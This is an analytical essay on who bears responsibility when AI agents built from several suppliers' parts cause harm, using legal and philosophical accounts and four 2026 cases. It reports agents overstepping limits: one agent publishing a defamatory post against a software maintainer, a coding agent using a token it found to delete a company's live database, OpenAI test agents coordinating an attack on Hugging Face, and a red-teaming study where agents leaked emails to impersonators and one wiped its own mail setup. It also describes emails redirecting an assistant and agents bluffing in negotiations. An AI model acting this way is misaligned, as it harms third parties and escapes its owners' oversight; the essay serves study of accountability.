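# Who is accountable when assembled AI tools pursue goals that nobody designed

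## The basics of assembled AI systems and accountability

A composite AI system combines a model from one company with software, tools and online services from others. Many AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, are built this way. Such a system can keep pursuing an outcome, and change tactics when something blocks it, even though no contributor planned for it to do so. When that behavior harms someone, several people or companies may each have had a little control over the system, or none may have had enough to be held accountable. Much of the disagreement over who should be accountable depends on how the parts fit together.

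### From a model to a composite system

A language model on its own takes in a prompt, returns text, and retains nothing afterwards. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Ian Foster (2026) calls it a stateless inference engine and contrasts it with a persistent agent. Suppose Dana has returned a $180 coat to an online shop and the refund has not arrived. She asks the model for an email demanding the money and gets a good one, but she has to paste it into her mail program and send it herself. If she comes back to the model tomorrow, she has to explain about the coat again.

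The next addition is a loop, a small program that puts the model's answer into a new prompt and calls the model again until a stopping condition is met. This program is the beginning of a scaffold, the software around a model that feeds it prompts, stores its memory, runs its tool calls and calls it again. With the loop, the system can list what a refund demand needs, draft one, compare the draft with the returns policy that Dana supplied and correct a wrong date. The model could already do any one of these stages on request, but it needed Dana to move it on to the next. The stopping condition is a line of code or a sentence in the prompt, which a person has to write and may forget to include.

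A memory file is a few lines of text that the scaffold saves at the end of a run and adds to the prompt at the start of the next. The file might record that a coat was returned and that a $180 refund was requested on March 3 but not yet paid, along with the goal of getting the refund. The model itself does not change, but the task now continues after the conversation ends, and so do mistakes about it. For example, the file may still list the refund as unpaid after the money has arrived.

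Tools connect the system to the outside world. The model produces a request in an agreed format, and the scaffold recognizes it and carries it out, for instance by sending an email through Dana's account. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) points out that tools have no agency of their own and do nothing until something invokes them. Yet the model, scaffold and tools together can send the demand, read the shop's answer and fit the next email to it.

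Tool access also creates two problems. First, being able to send mail or spend money does not give a system permission to do so for every goal, a distinction Foster draws between capability and authority. Second, the shop's reply enters the prompt as text next to Dana's instructions, with no structural mark to distinguish an observation from a command, so a sentence in someone else's email can redirect the assistant.

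So far, Dana has started every run. With a scheduler, runs can start without her. In OpenClaw, software that people install to run a personal agent, a feature called "heartbeat" gives the model a turn every 30 minutes by default (48 times a day), or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. In another version of OpenClaw, setup creates an active "Proactive check" job with the same usual interval, which the owner can change or delete. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* documents a similar feature, which wakes an idle session when its timer comes due, without a new message from anyone.

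Together, the timer and the memory file can lead to repeated reminders. When the scaffold calls the model at 9:30, the prompt contains a line about an unpaid refund and the inbox holds no answer, so a reminder is a natural next step. The same is true at 10:00. A sensible model may well wait a few days, but if nobody wrote a rule about waiting, nothing guarantees that it will.

The last addition is a second model that splits "recover the $180" into subtasks and hands them out. The subtasks are to find a manager's address, look up the consumer rules, and dispute the charge with the card company. The system can now try several routes at once, so one dead end no longer stops it. Miehling and colleagues use a two-agent system to show how this changes the system's freedom. Each agent alone can choose only how to reach a goal that something else has set. Once the first agent sets the goal for the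 second, the pair has some freedom over goals as well. As the chain gets longer, the person's original instruction constrains each further subgoal less.

Foster adds that an agent may start child agents that keep running after it stops. In Dana's case, the agent disputing the charge may continue after the shop has paid, because the message about the payment went to a different agent. The shop then pays $180 twice, and its support staff have several dozen emails to read.

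### Functional agency

Whether the thing that wrote to the shop counts as an agent depends on the definition, and statutes have their own. Miehling and colleagues use the term functional agency, which looks only at what a system does and leaves aside whether it experiences anything. A system has it under three conditions:

- it can generate actions toward some objective, using information from its environment;
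- it can represent how actions relate to outcomes;
- when that relationship changes, it can adapt so that it maintains or improves its performance toward the objective.

All three come in degrees. A thermostat acts on temperature readings, but it has no model of outcomes and cannot adapt, so it falls outside the definition. A self-driving car models what steering and braking will do and adjusts to road conditions. Some robotic grippers go further and update their own control policy after failed grasps. The paper rates a bare language model below the car on modeling outcomes because it holds correlations between prompts and responses. The language model also adapts only within a session. Humans rank highest, since they can imagine what would have happened had they acted differently and can discard a whole strategy.

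The paper's central claim is that the whole system can rank high on these scales while every component ranks low. Dana's assistant shows how that might happen. It sends a polite email and gets no reply, then sends another that cites the consumer rules and gets an answer within the hour. The scaffold saves a note that citing the rules works. The model retains none of this, and the file only stores the note. But the system as a whole has tried something, observed the result and changed its approach, which is much closer to what the car does than to what the model does alone.

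The modest claim, that assembly adds agency, follows almost directly from the mechanics. The stronger claim, that causal reasoning and a kind of self-monitoring could emerge from interaction, is a conjecture. The paper supports it by analogy with infants who learn by handling objects, theories of the brain as a machine for reducing prediction errors, and groups whose members calibrate their confidence against one another. It does not measure a composite system against its parts. Its low rating of the model also dates from early 2025. Newer models plan and check their own work more, so more of a current system's agency may come from the model and less from the assembly. That matters when dividing responsibility between the company that trained the model and the person who assembled the system.

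Miehling and colleagues also say that emergence is not automatic, and that someone has to design or facilitate the properties it relies on. This makes "nobody designed it" hard to defend if it means that nobody designed any part of the system. Somebody chose to give Dana's assistant a memory and a timer, even if they didn't intend it to pester a shop.

Foster reaches a similar conclusion from computer science. His slogan is that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An ordinary program's rule for responding to a situation exists before anyone runs it, whereas an agent generates its course of action as it goes. Foster breaks an agent into four elements, written (*G*, Π, *M*, *E*): a goal specification, a generator of courses of action, a memory, and an interface to the environment. A stateless model does not qualify, because it lacks memory and pursues no goal from one interaction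 to the next. By this definition, no single supplier delivered an agent in Dana's case, because the goal began with her, the generator relies on a model company's product, the memory belongs to the scaffold, and the interface runs through a mail service.

### Four things that may be undesigned

The complaint that nobody designed a system's behavior can refer to several different facts, and they point to different people.

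Sometimes nobody designed the system to be an agent. Perhaps Dana wanted a writing aid. She turned on the memory so that it would keep her address and preferred tone, gave it access to her mail so that it could quote earlier messages, and left the timer on because setup had enabled it. Each choice was reasonable, and she never decided to have an agent, but the resulting system meets all three conditions for functional agency.

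In other cases people did intend to have an agent, but its particular goal surprises them. Dana asked for a refund from the shop, and a planning model added the dispute with the card company as a subtask. A line in an incoming email could also have changed the goal. Foster lists questions that existing software abstractions do not settle: who may create or modify a goal, which constraints a subgoal inherits, and when a system should abandon a goal. Better engineering will not remove the problem entirely. Miehling and colleagues borrow a point from the economics of contracts, where no two parties can plan for every contingency in advance. A user cannot specify what is acceptable in every situation either, so something has to fill the gaps in her instructions.

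A system's persistence is a separate issue from its goal. Dana may have wanted exactly this goal, but only one email about it. The system sent forty because it had a memory file, a timer running at a default interval, and no rule about when to stop.

Interactions among several agents can also produce behavior that nobody designed. Suppose the shop uses an AI agent to answer its mail. Dana's assistant sends a reminder, the shop's agent promises to look into it, the promise prompts another question, and the exchange continues for days. Each system works as its builder intended, but nobody designed the exchange because nobody considered the two systems together.

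Whoever set the timer's default could have prevented the persistence but done little about the shop's agent. An outcome that nobody designed can still be foreseeable. A builder who leaves out a stopping rule has not designed the endless reminders, but he might easily have predicted them.

### The parties in the supply chain

Four roles recur in disputes about composite systems. Together, the parties whose components or decisions went into a system make up its supply chain.

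| Role | What the party does | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the underlying model | The company whose model writes the emails and plans |
| Tool provider | Supplies a service or interface that the system calls | The mail service; the card company's dispute form |
| Assembler | Joins the parts into a working system | Whoever connected model, scaffold, memory, timer and mail account |
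| Deployer | Puts the system to use | Dana |

A person or company can hold more than one of these roles, and a role can be shared. If Dana installed the software and connected her own accounts, she is both assembler and deployer. The people who wrote the scaffold are a separate party and may never have heard of her. A company that sells a finished agent built on its own model is both model developer and assembler. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agentic systems, has case studies of a browser agent, a chatbot with agent features and a customizable agent builder for businesses. A customer who uses the builder to choose tools and instructions does part of the assembling.

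Each component can also have its own supply chain. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes this pattern in pre-trained models, which large companies release for many purposes and others then put to one specific use. If harm results from the gap between the general design and the specific use, some of the blame may lie with the model's creator for not saying clearly what the model was for, and some with the user for not checking that it was suitable. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues consider these responsibilities hard to separate.

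### Accountability and liability

Recent writing on algorithms relies heavily on a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between two sides, an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain what it did and defend it. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences may be a fine or only a ruined reputation, but they must be possible. Publishing information without that possibility is transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability, not a form of it. By this test, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* makes agents more transparent but does not make anyone accountable.

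Bovens had European public bodies in mind, and his actors are people and organizations. Cranefield and Oren (2026) suggest in *Designing for Accountable Agents* that software could fill part of the actor's role. They imagine earthquake-relief robots that explain a late delivery to a human operator, who uses the explanation to fix a rule that all the robots follow. But when the operator's own order to postpone maintenance later disables several drones, the inquiry traces the failure to the operator, who had not consulted a technician. Dana's assistant might likewise give a helpful account of its emails, but it has no money to repay the shop.

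Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise remedy it. It overlaps with accountability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cautions that focusing only on who must compensate leaves out much of what people want from responsibility, including an explanation of what happened.

Two forms of liability matter most here. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. To recover its second $180 for negligence, the shop would have to show that somebody failed to take such care, say by releasing an assistant that files card disputes without first checking for a payment. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness, but the shop would still have to connect its loss to a party on whom the law places that kind of risk.

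### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The difficulty of finding the right party to hold accountable is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Thompson (1980) named it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone collectively, because he thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging individuals by what they caused and what they willed.

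Under the criteria in Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017), a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her act or omission was one of its causes and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. These criteria rule out some familiar excuses. An assembler cannot excuse shipping a careless default by saying that a competitor would have shipped it otherwise, because the competitor could say the same and then nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither negligent nor deliberate. An executive can therefore be responsible for a blunder she did not foresee if she should have known that blunders of that kind were probable.

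Thompson concedes that the blame assigned to individuals may add up to less than the harm warrants. He therefore wants organizations to appoint people in advance to watch for structural faults and correct them, so that they can be blamed if they fail to. He notes the irony that this remedy for the problem of many hands involves even more people.

Thompson and Bovens both assume an organization, and a composite system often lacks one. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the organization itself to account, start with its head and let blame pass down the chain of command, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each person by his own contribution. Dana, the scaffold's authors, the model company and the mail service have no common employer or boss, which rules out the first two. The forum can still make one party answer for everything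 or work out each party's share. Bovens finds judging people by their contributions morally much more adequate. He objects that picking any member ignores the difference between, say, a director who ordered secret accounts and a statistician who merely processed data. But working out shares requires knowing who contributed what, which is hard to establish when many people are involved.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisit the four levels at which she said it operates. Institutions produce software without any one person making all the decisions. Different groups write different modules. Programs depend on other programs, which may be unreliable. Hardware can fail in ways that are hard to tell apart from faults in the code.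 A composite system adds to the problem because many people have already worked on the model at its center before anyone connects it to anything else.

Nissenbaum described three more barriers to accountability: excusing errors as inevitable bugs, blaming the computer, and an industry that owned its software while disclaiming liability for it. She compared blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but intends nothing. Similarly, a system can meet all three conditions for functional agency without being an appropriate target of blame.

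The problem of many hands involves too many candidates for responsibility, but in *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) described a case with none. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. On his account, an operating manual transfers control to the operator by describing how the machine will behave. An operator who follows the manual accepts the consequences, but if the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns her house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

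Learning machines upset this division. Matthias imagines an office elevator that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since delivery, so nobody could have predicted what it would do. Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over such a machine's actions to be responsible for them. He concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional concepts cannot bridge.

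The argument needs some adjustment to fit Dana's assistant. Matthias's elevator escapes control because it learns, and he stresses that nobody can read what a neural network has stored. The assistant's model need not change at all while she uses it. Most of what changes is the memory file, which anyone can open and correct, much as Matthias says one can with older rule-based programs, though it may remain unclear why the model turned a line in the file into a fortieth email. Control is lost here because the model developer and the mail service each document only their own product, and no manual covers the two joined to a timer unless the assembler writes one. This version of the gap looks easier to close than the one Matthias described.

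Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the argument, but the control principle suits blame better than it suits payment. Strict liability exists to assign losses without proof of carelessness, and even Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. Later writers have divided the gap into different kinds. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes between cases where there is nobody to give a public account of the harm, nobody to take the blame, and nobody to pay. One of these problems can be solved while another remains. A court could order someone to repay the shop's $180 while accepting that no one deserves blame, and the shop might still never learn why the dispute went ahead.

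## Four cases of behavior nobody designed

Between February and July 2026, AI agents attacked a programmer's reputation, wiped an email setup in a laboratory, deleted a company's database and joined a mass attack on another company's systems. In each case, the agents' owners didn't ask for the result, or say they didn't. The cases differ in who supplied the parts and in which aspect of the behavior nobody designed.

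### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People can propose changes to it on GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code. In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal, which looked like the work of an AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported at the time that the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long and appeared under the name MJ Rathbun.

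OpenClaw's developers supplied the scaffold and a default instruction file. Models from several companies generated the text, and the agent used GitHub's command-line tool to publish its code, comments and blog posts. One anonymous person joined these parts and started the agent, so that person was both assembler and deployer.

The deployer came forward six days after the attack but remained anonymous. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on Shambaugh's site, The Shamblog, reproduces the deployer's account. The deployer called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software by finding bugs, fixing them and submitting the fixes. The deployer told the agent to set up and manage its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, and to blog about its work so that the deployer could check on it without getting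 messages. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the deployer usually told it to respond without asking. The deployer denies having told it to attack Shambaugh or having read the post before it appeared. When complaints arrived, the deployer's only advice to the agent was to act more professionally.

The deployer also switched among models from different companies so that no single company saw all of the agent's work. Perhaps none of them saw both the rejection and the attack.

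Much of the argument about blame concerns a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character in plain English. OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation for the agent to revise the file, so the deployer, the agent or both may have written the text. MJ Rathbun's copy described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private material, and everything else was "fair game". Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

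The deployer could not say when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added to the file. If the deployer wrote them, Shambaugh considers the attack a predictable result of careless instructions, even if nobody intended it. If the agent added them, the deployer was careless to let a system rewrite its own instructions unchecked. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like AI writing. The file also included an instruction for the agent to notify its user of any change, which makes it a little harder to believe that the deployer knew nothing. Shambaugh suspects that the deployer and the agent each wrote some of the lines.

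Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the deployer ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. His best evidence is a record of the account's activity, available for download on The Shamblog. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in, and the agent apologized later in the same period. Shambaugh adds that the research and long posts came too quickly for a person to have done them by hand.

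The record is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence that nobody was steering it. The deployer could have sent the agent a message at any point in those 59 hours, and Shambaugh has no logs beyond what happened on GitHub. The deployer is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down any involvement. As for the 5%, Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. His odds are a personal judgment, but as the target of the attack, he might have been expected to believe the deployer less.

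The deployer's conduct over the next six days is easier to judge. A deployer who hadn't read the post could plead ignorance on the day it appeared, but not after the agent had passed on the complaints. The deployer left the agent running for all six days and has not explained why. Shambaugh guesses that the experiment had become too interesting to stop.

The harm was to Shambaugh's reputation. About a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh thinks he contained the damage by publishing his own account the same day, and that most people would be less prepared. The published accounts mention no payment, and the deployer apologized only conditionally, "if this 'experiment' personally harmed you". The attack stayed online after the agent posted its own apology. Shambaugh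 asked the deployer to shut the agent down, and the account then went quiet.

He contrasts this with a mistake that the news site Ars Technica made while covering the story. Its reporter used AI to generate quotations and attributed them to Shambaugh. The site published a statement, the reporter apologized by name, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to criticize. That comes close to the relationship Bovens describes between an actor and a forum. MJ Rathbun's critics had a forum, but the only actor they could have questioned was anonymous.

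Most likely, nobody designed the goal in this case. The deployer wanted an agent and deliberately made it persistent, but its effort to get code accepted turned into an effort to discredit the person who had rejected it. If the 20% possibility is true, somebody chose that goal, and the case is ordinary harassment carried out with a new tool.

### PocketOS and its deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and worked on its code with Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted PocketOS's live database on Friday, April 24, 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon" in a post that Cape Argus' *AI Coding Agent Cursor Deletes PocketOS Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates to April 25. Euronews'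 *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) less precisely puts the outage "over the weekend".

According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where programmers try out changes away from the live service, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It searched for another way in and found an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used the token to send Railway one command to delete a volume (a unit of storage) that held the live database. The backups were lost with it. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface did not require confirmation.

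Each of the four companies controlled something that mattered:

| Company | What it supplied | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model | How readily the model guesses, or takes a drastic step, when something blocks it |
| Cursor | The coding agent built around the model | The agent's standing instructions, and the guardrails and approval steps that can stop a command |
| Railway | Hosting, and the interface for managing it | What a token permits, whether a deletion can be undone, and how it stores backups |
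| PocketOS | Its code, its project rules and the token | Where it kept the token, what the agent could reach, and whether it had a separate recent backup |

Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can stop destructive commands, and in December 2025 a member of its team had acknowledged a critical bug in a mode that was supposed to keep the agent from acting without approval. Crane adds that he was paying for the most expensive class of model, so nobody could tell him he should have used a better one. He put off the question of how responsible the model itself was.

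News coverage emphasized the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model composes such an answer afterwards from the text in front of it, and the answer may not match whatever produced the command. Also, the one system rule quoted at length forbids destructive commands in *git*, the program that tracks changes to code. Deleting a database through Railway's interface violates the spirit of that rule but not its wording.

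Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the main point. A deletion sent through the programming interface took effect at once, while the same deletion on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token carries full powers. Customers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, he writes, but this one had access to the whole account. He concedes, however, that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option created an overly powerful token.

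Both companies had reasons to blame someone else, so what Railway admits about its own product is probably the most reliable part of the record. Those admissions still leave PocketOS with some responsibility. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew what the token could do, and that they would never have stored it if they had. But the company left the token in a file the agent could read, and its most recent recoverable backup was three months old.

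Crane and Abdelwahab have a similar disagreement over what Railway offers now. The day before the deletion, Railway promoted a new connection for AI agents. Crane says it rests on the same permissions model. Abdelwahab says it uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and that the agent bypassed such protections by calling an older interface directly.

On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild three months of bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some newer clients whose accounts no longer existed in the restored database. Two days later Railway recovered the missing data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).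 The early reports of permanent loss are therefore out of date. The remaining harm was an outage of more than 30 hours and a weekend of emergency work for small businesses that had no say in these choices.

Railway repaired the damage and changed its interface so that any deletion can be undone within 48 hours. It did not offer compensation in its post. Crane had contacted lawyers before the recovery. At the time of the recovery, Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

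The roles are hard to assign even in a neutral catalog. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, which also dates the deletion to April 24, lists Anthropic, Cursor and Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, as developers, and PocketOS as both the deployer and a victim. It includes Railway's interface among the systems involved but does not list Railway as a responsible party, although Crane called Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's.

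In this case a person assigned the routine task, and the system added the deletion as a subgoal that nobody designed, to get past an obstacle. Only one agent was involved, and the event lasted nine seconds, so persistence played no part. Railway's interface carried out the command as it would have for any program with a valid token. But the loss required three things that no company had considered together: an agent that searches for credentials, a token with too much power, and a deletion that nobody could undo.

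### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, intending each to work independently, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. About 1,200 of them coordinated instead, though nobody had designed them to, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

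### Agents of Chaos

The fourth case is a study, so its setup is known in much more detail. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents real tools and invited people to try to break the agents. The team used OpenClaw, the scaffold that MJ Rathbun's deployer also used. Four of the six named agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights are public, and two ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine running around the clock, a memory, a Proton email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit their own instruction files.

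Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks probing the agents with impersonation, false urgency and other kinds of pressure. The paper presents eleven case studies and counts at least ten significant security breaches. It also describes five unsuccessful attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email. The aim was to show that agents can fail in such ways under realistic conditions, not to estimate how often they do, so the counts don't give a failure rate.

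The best-known failure began when a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which she did not own, to keep a made-up password confidential. Ash agreed. When it then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting individual emails. She kept pressing, and it looked for alternatives and eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm.

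Ash then wiped the email setup on its own machine and reported that the account reset was complete. The message was still in the mailbox on Proton's website, where the owner could see it, so Ash had destroyed its own access to email without making the secret any safer. Email had taken a lot of human help to set up, and the owner, who responded "You broke my toy", had to reinstall it by hand.

The secret was fictional and all that was lost was somebody's time, but the case involves someone outside the usual four roles. The person who asked for the deletion was a stranger with access to a chat channel, and she had not trained the model, supplied a tool, assembled the system or deployed it. The owner and the model company had both shaped how Ash would respond to her. The paper raises, but does not answer, the question of which of them is responsible when the values they have given an agent conflict.

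Other agents gave strangers information they should have withheld. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. In another test, an agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email but disclosed it when asked for the whole message. The undesigned goal in these cases came from outside the agent, much as a line in an incoming email might redirect Dana's assistant.

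The day after the reset, Ash's owner asked it to summarize the previous day and post about it, and Ash published an account on Moltbook. Another agent there, which none of the researchers controlled, put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials in their laboratory, but nothing came of the accusation.

The study offers much less support for the idea that agents will keep pursuing goals by themselves. People started most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw's heartbeat and scheduling features could have let an agent write itself a list of steps and work through them. The agents rarely did this, even when told to act autonomously, and usually asked for instructions instead. This was partly because software faults often stopped scheduled tasks from running. But after the team installed a newer version on February 10, they still saw this behavior only when somebody had explicitly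 asked for it.

Shapira and colleagues place their agents at the third of six levels of autonomy, meaning that the agents could carry out subtasks but could not reliably recognize when a task was beyond them. Ash's reset is an example. Ash adapted to an obstacle by finding another route, but it had a poor model of how that route would affect its owner. These agents, studied in early 2026, were reluctant to act without instructions, but the behavior of OpenAI's agents in July suggests that this reluctance may not be typical of newer systems.

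### How well the cases fit the question

Somebody deliberately used an agent in all four cases. MJ Rathbun's deployer wanted an autonomous programmer, PocketOS used a coding agent, OpenAI was testing agents, and the researchers installed agents to study them. None of these cases matches the thought experiment about Dana, whose writing aid becomes an agent through a memory file and a default timer even though no part was sold or set up as one.

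These incidents don't show harm from accidental persistence either. MJ Rathbun kept going for 59 hours because its deployer had asked for reminders for almost everything. The laboratory agents also had OpenClaw's timers, but these were unreliable and the agents made little use of them. A default timer could still cause the same trouble as Dana's, but that conclusion rests on how the software works, not on these incidents.

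The cases fit better if the complaint is about goals or coordination, although "nobody designed the goal" covers quite different situations. MJ Rathbun's aim seems to have changed from contributing code to punishing a critic. The agent at PocketOS had an assigned task throughout but chose a disastrous way to do it. Ash took up a stranger's request and proposed a disastrous method itself, but a human approved that method twice. Only OpenAI's agents clearly developed a joint effort that no person had asked for or approved.

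That case, however, is little help in deciding how to divide responsibility among suppliers, because OpenAI ran both the agents and the test and promised to fix the safeguards. Hugging Face would have known which company to call. The MJ Rathbun case involved several suppliers, but one person made nearly all the decisions that mattered and then stayed anonymous, so the main obstacle to accountability was finding that person.

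The PocketOS case is the closest match. Four companies each controlled part of what happened, and none of them had asked for the deletion. But people had made most of the choices that led to it, since somebody at PocketOS stored the token and somebody at Railway built an interface that could delete a live database without confirmation or any way to undo it. Railway did the most to put things right, though it had supplied neither the model nor the agent.

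## The view that the deployer already answers under existing law

In each of these four cases, somebody chose to run an agent. On one view, that choice largely settles who should answer for any harm it did, because software is a tool and whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. Courts already deal with careless people and with employers whose staff cause harm, so on this view they need no new legal category for AI.

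The best reason to accept this view is that otherwise companies could avoid liability by replacing employees with AI agents. Suppose the shop that sold Dana her coat replaces a customer service clerk with an AI agent, and the agent promises a refund that the shop won't pay. If the shop had to honor the clerk's promises but not the agent's, it would have a reason to replace the clerk even if the agent were worse at the job. The security expert Schneier (2026) makes the same argument about writers, lawyers and doctors in *AI and Liability*, and concludes that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

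The deployer can also often prevent the harm. Dana did not train the model, but she gave the assistant a goal and access to her mail, and she could have switched it off after the third reminder. She is also easy to find because her name is on the emails, while the shop cannot tell which company's model wrote them.

This view predates today's AI agents. David Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) describes sophisticated machines as agents or instruments of the people and companies behind them, but adds that fully autonomous machines may be quite different.

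### Intent without a mind

One obstacle is that many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If an agent writes and publishes the statement while its deployer is asleep, it is hard to say who had that state of mind.

Two American law professors, Ayres and Balkin (2024), reply in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts have long dealt with missing or hidden intentions. Sometimes courts ascribe an intention. Someone who acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain to follow counts as having intended it. In other cases courts ignore intention and measure conduct against an objective standard, usually reasonable care.

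Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI, always holding people or firms liable and never the program. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule makes a human liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use the program would instead have to act reasonably. Higher standards would still apply, so a firm that used AI to do a trustee's work would owe its clients the highest level of care.

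They defend this by asking why the law requires proof of intent. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required proof of the defendant's state of mind because people who fear prosecution may censor their own lawful speech. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect, but its deployer has both and might give up a useful agent for fear of a lawsuit. The reasonableness standard reduces this problem, since a careful deployer would not be liable, but doesn't remove it.

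*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) goes further and argues that legal intent has never been a description of anyone's inner state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Companies have no minds, yet courts convict them of crimes by imputing an employee's state of mind to the company or by adding together what several employees knew.

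Gervais and Nay ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional makes sense for a particular legal purpose. They would consider how much initiative the system takes, whether it persists when blocked, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain what it did, and how risky the setting is. The same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a prosecution.

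They also ran two experiments. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the researchers introduced failures such as missing software and wrong file permissions. Over fifty trials the agent kept changing its approach and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different objective. In the second, two agents negotiated a software license a hundred times. The agents always reached a deal, and they invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

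Gervais and Nay conclude that deployers who know that agents persist and bluff cannot plausibly call the consequences an accident. The results apply better to PocketOS than to MJ Rathbun, because they show an agent holding on to an assigned objective. They are not evidence about how an agent might acquire an objective that nobody gave it. The article reports few figures for the other things it set out to measure. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, built, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with little human steering.

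### The price of a precaution

Most claims for accidental harm do not require proof of intent. In the United States the default standard is negligence, and one way to decide what reasonable care requires is to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent.

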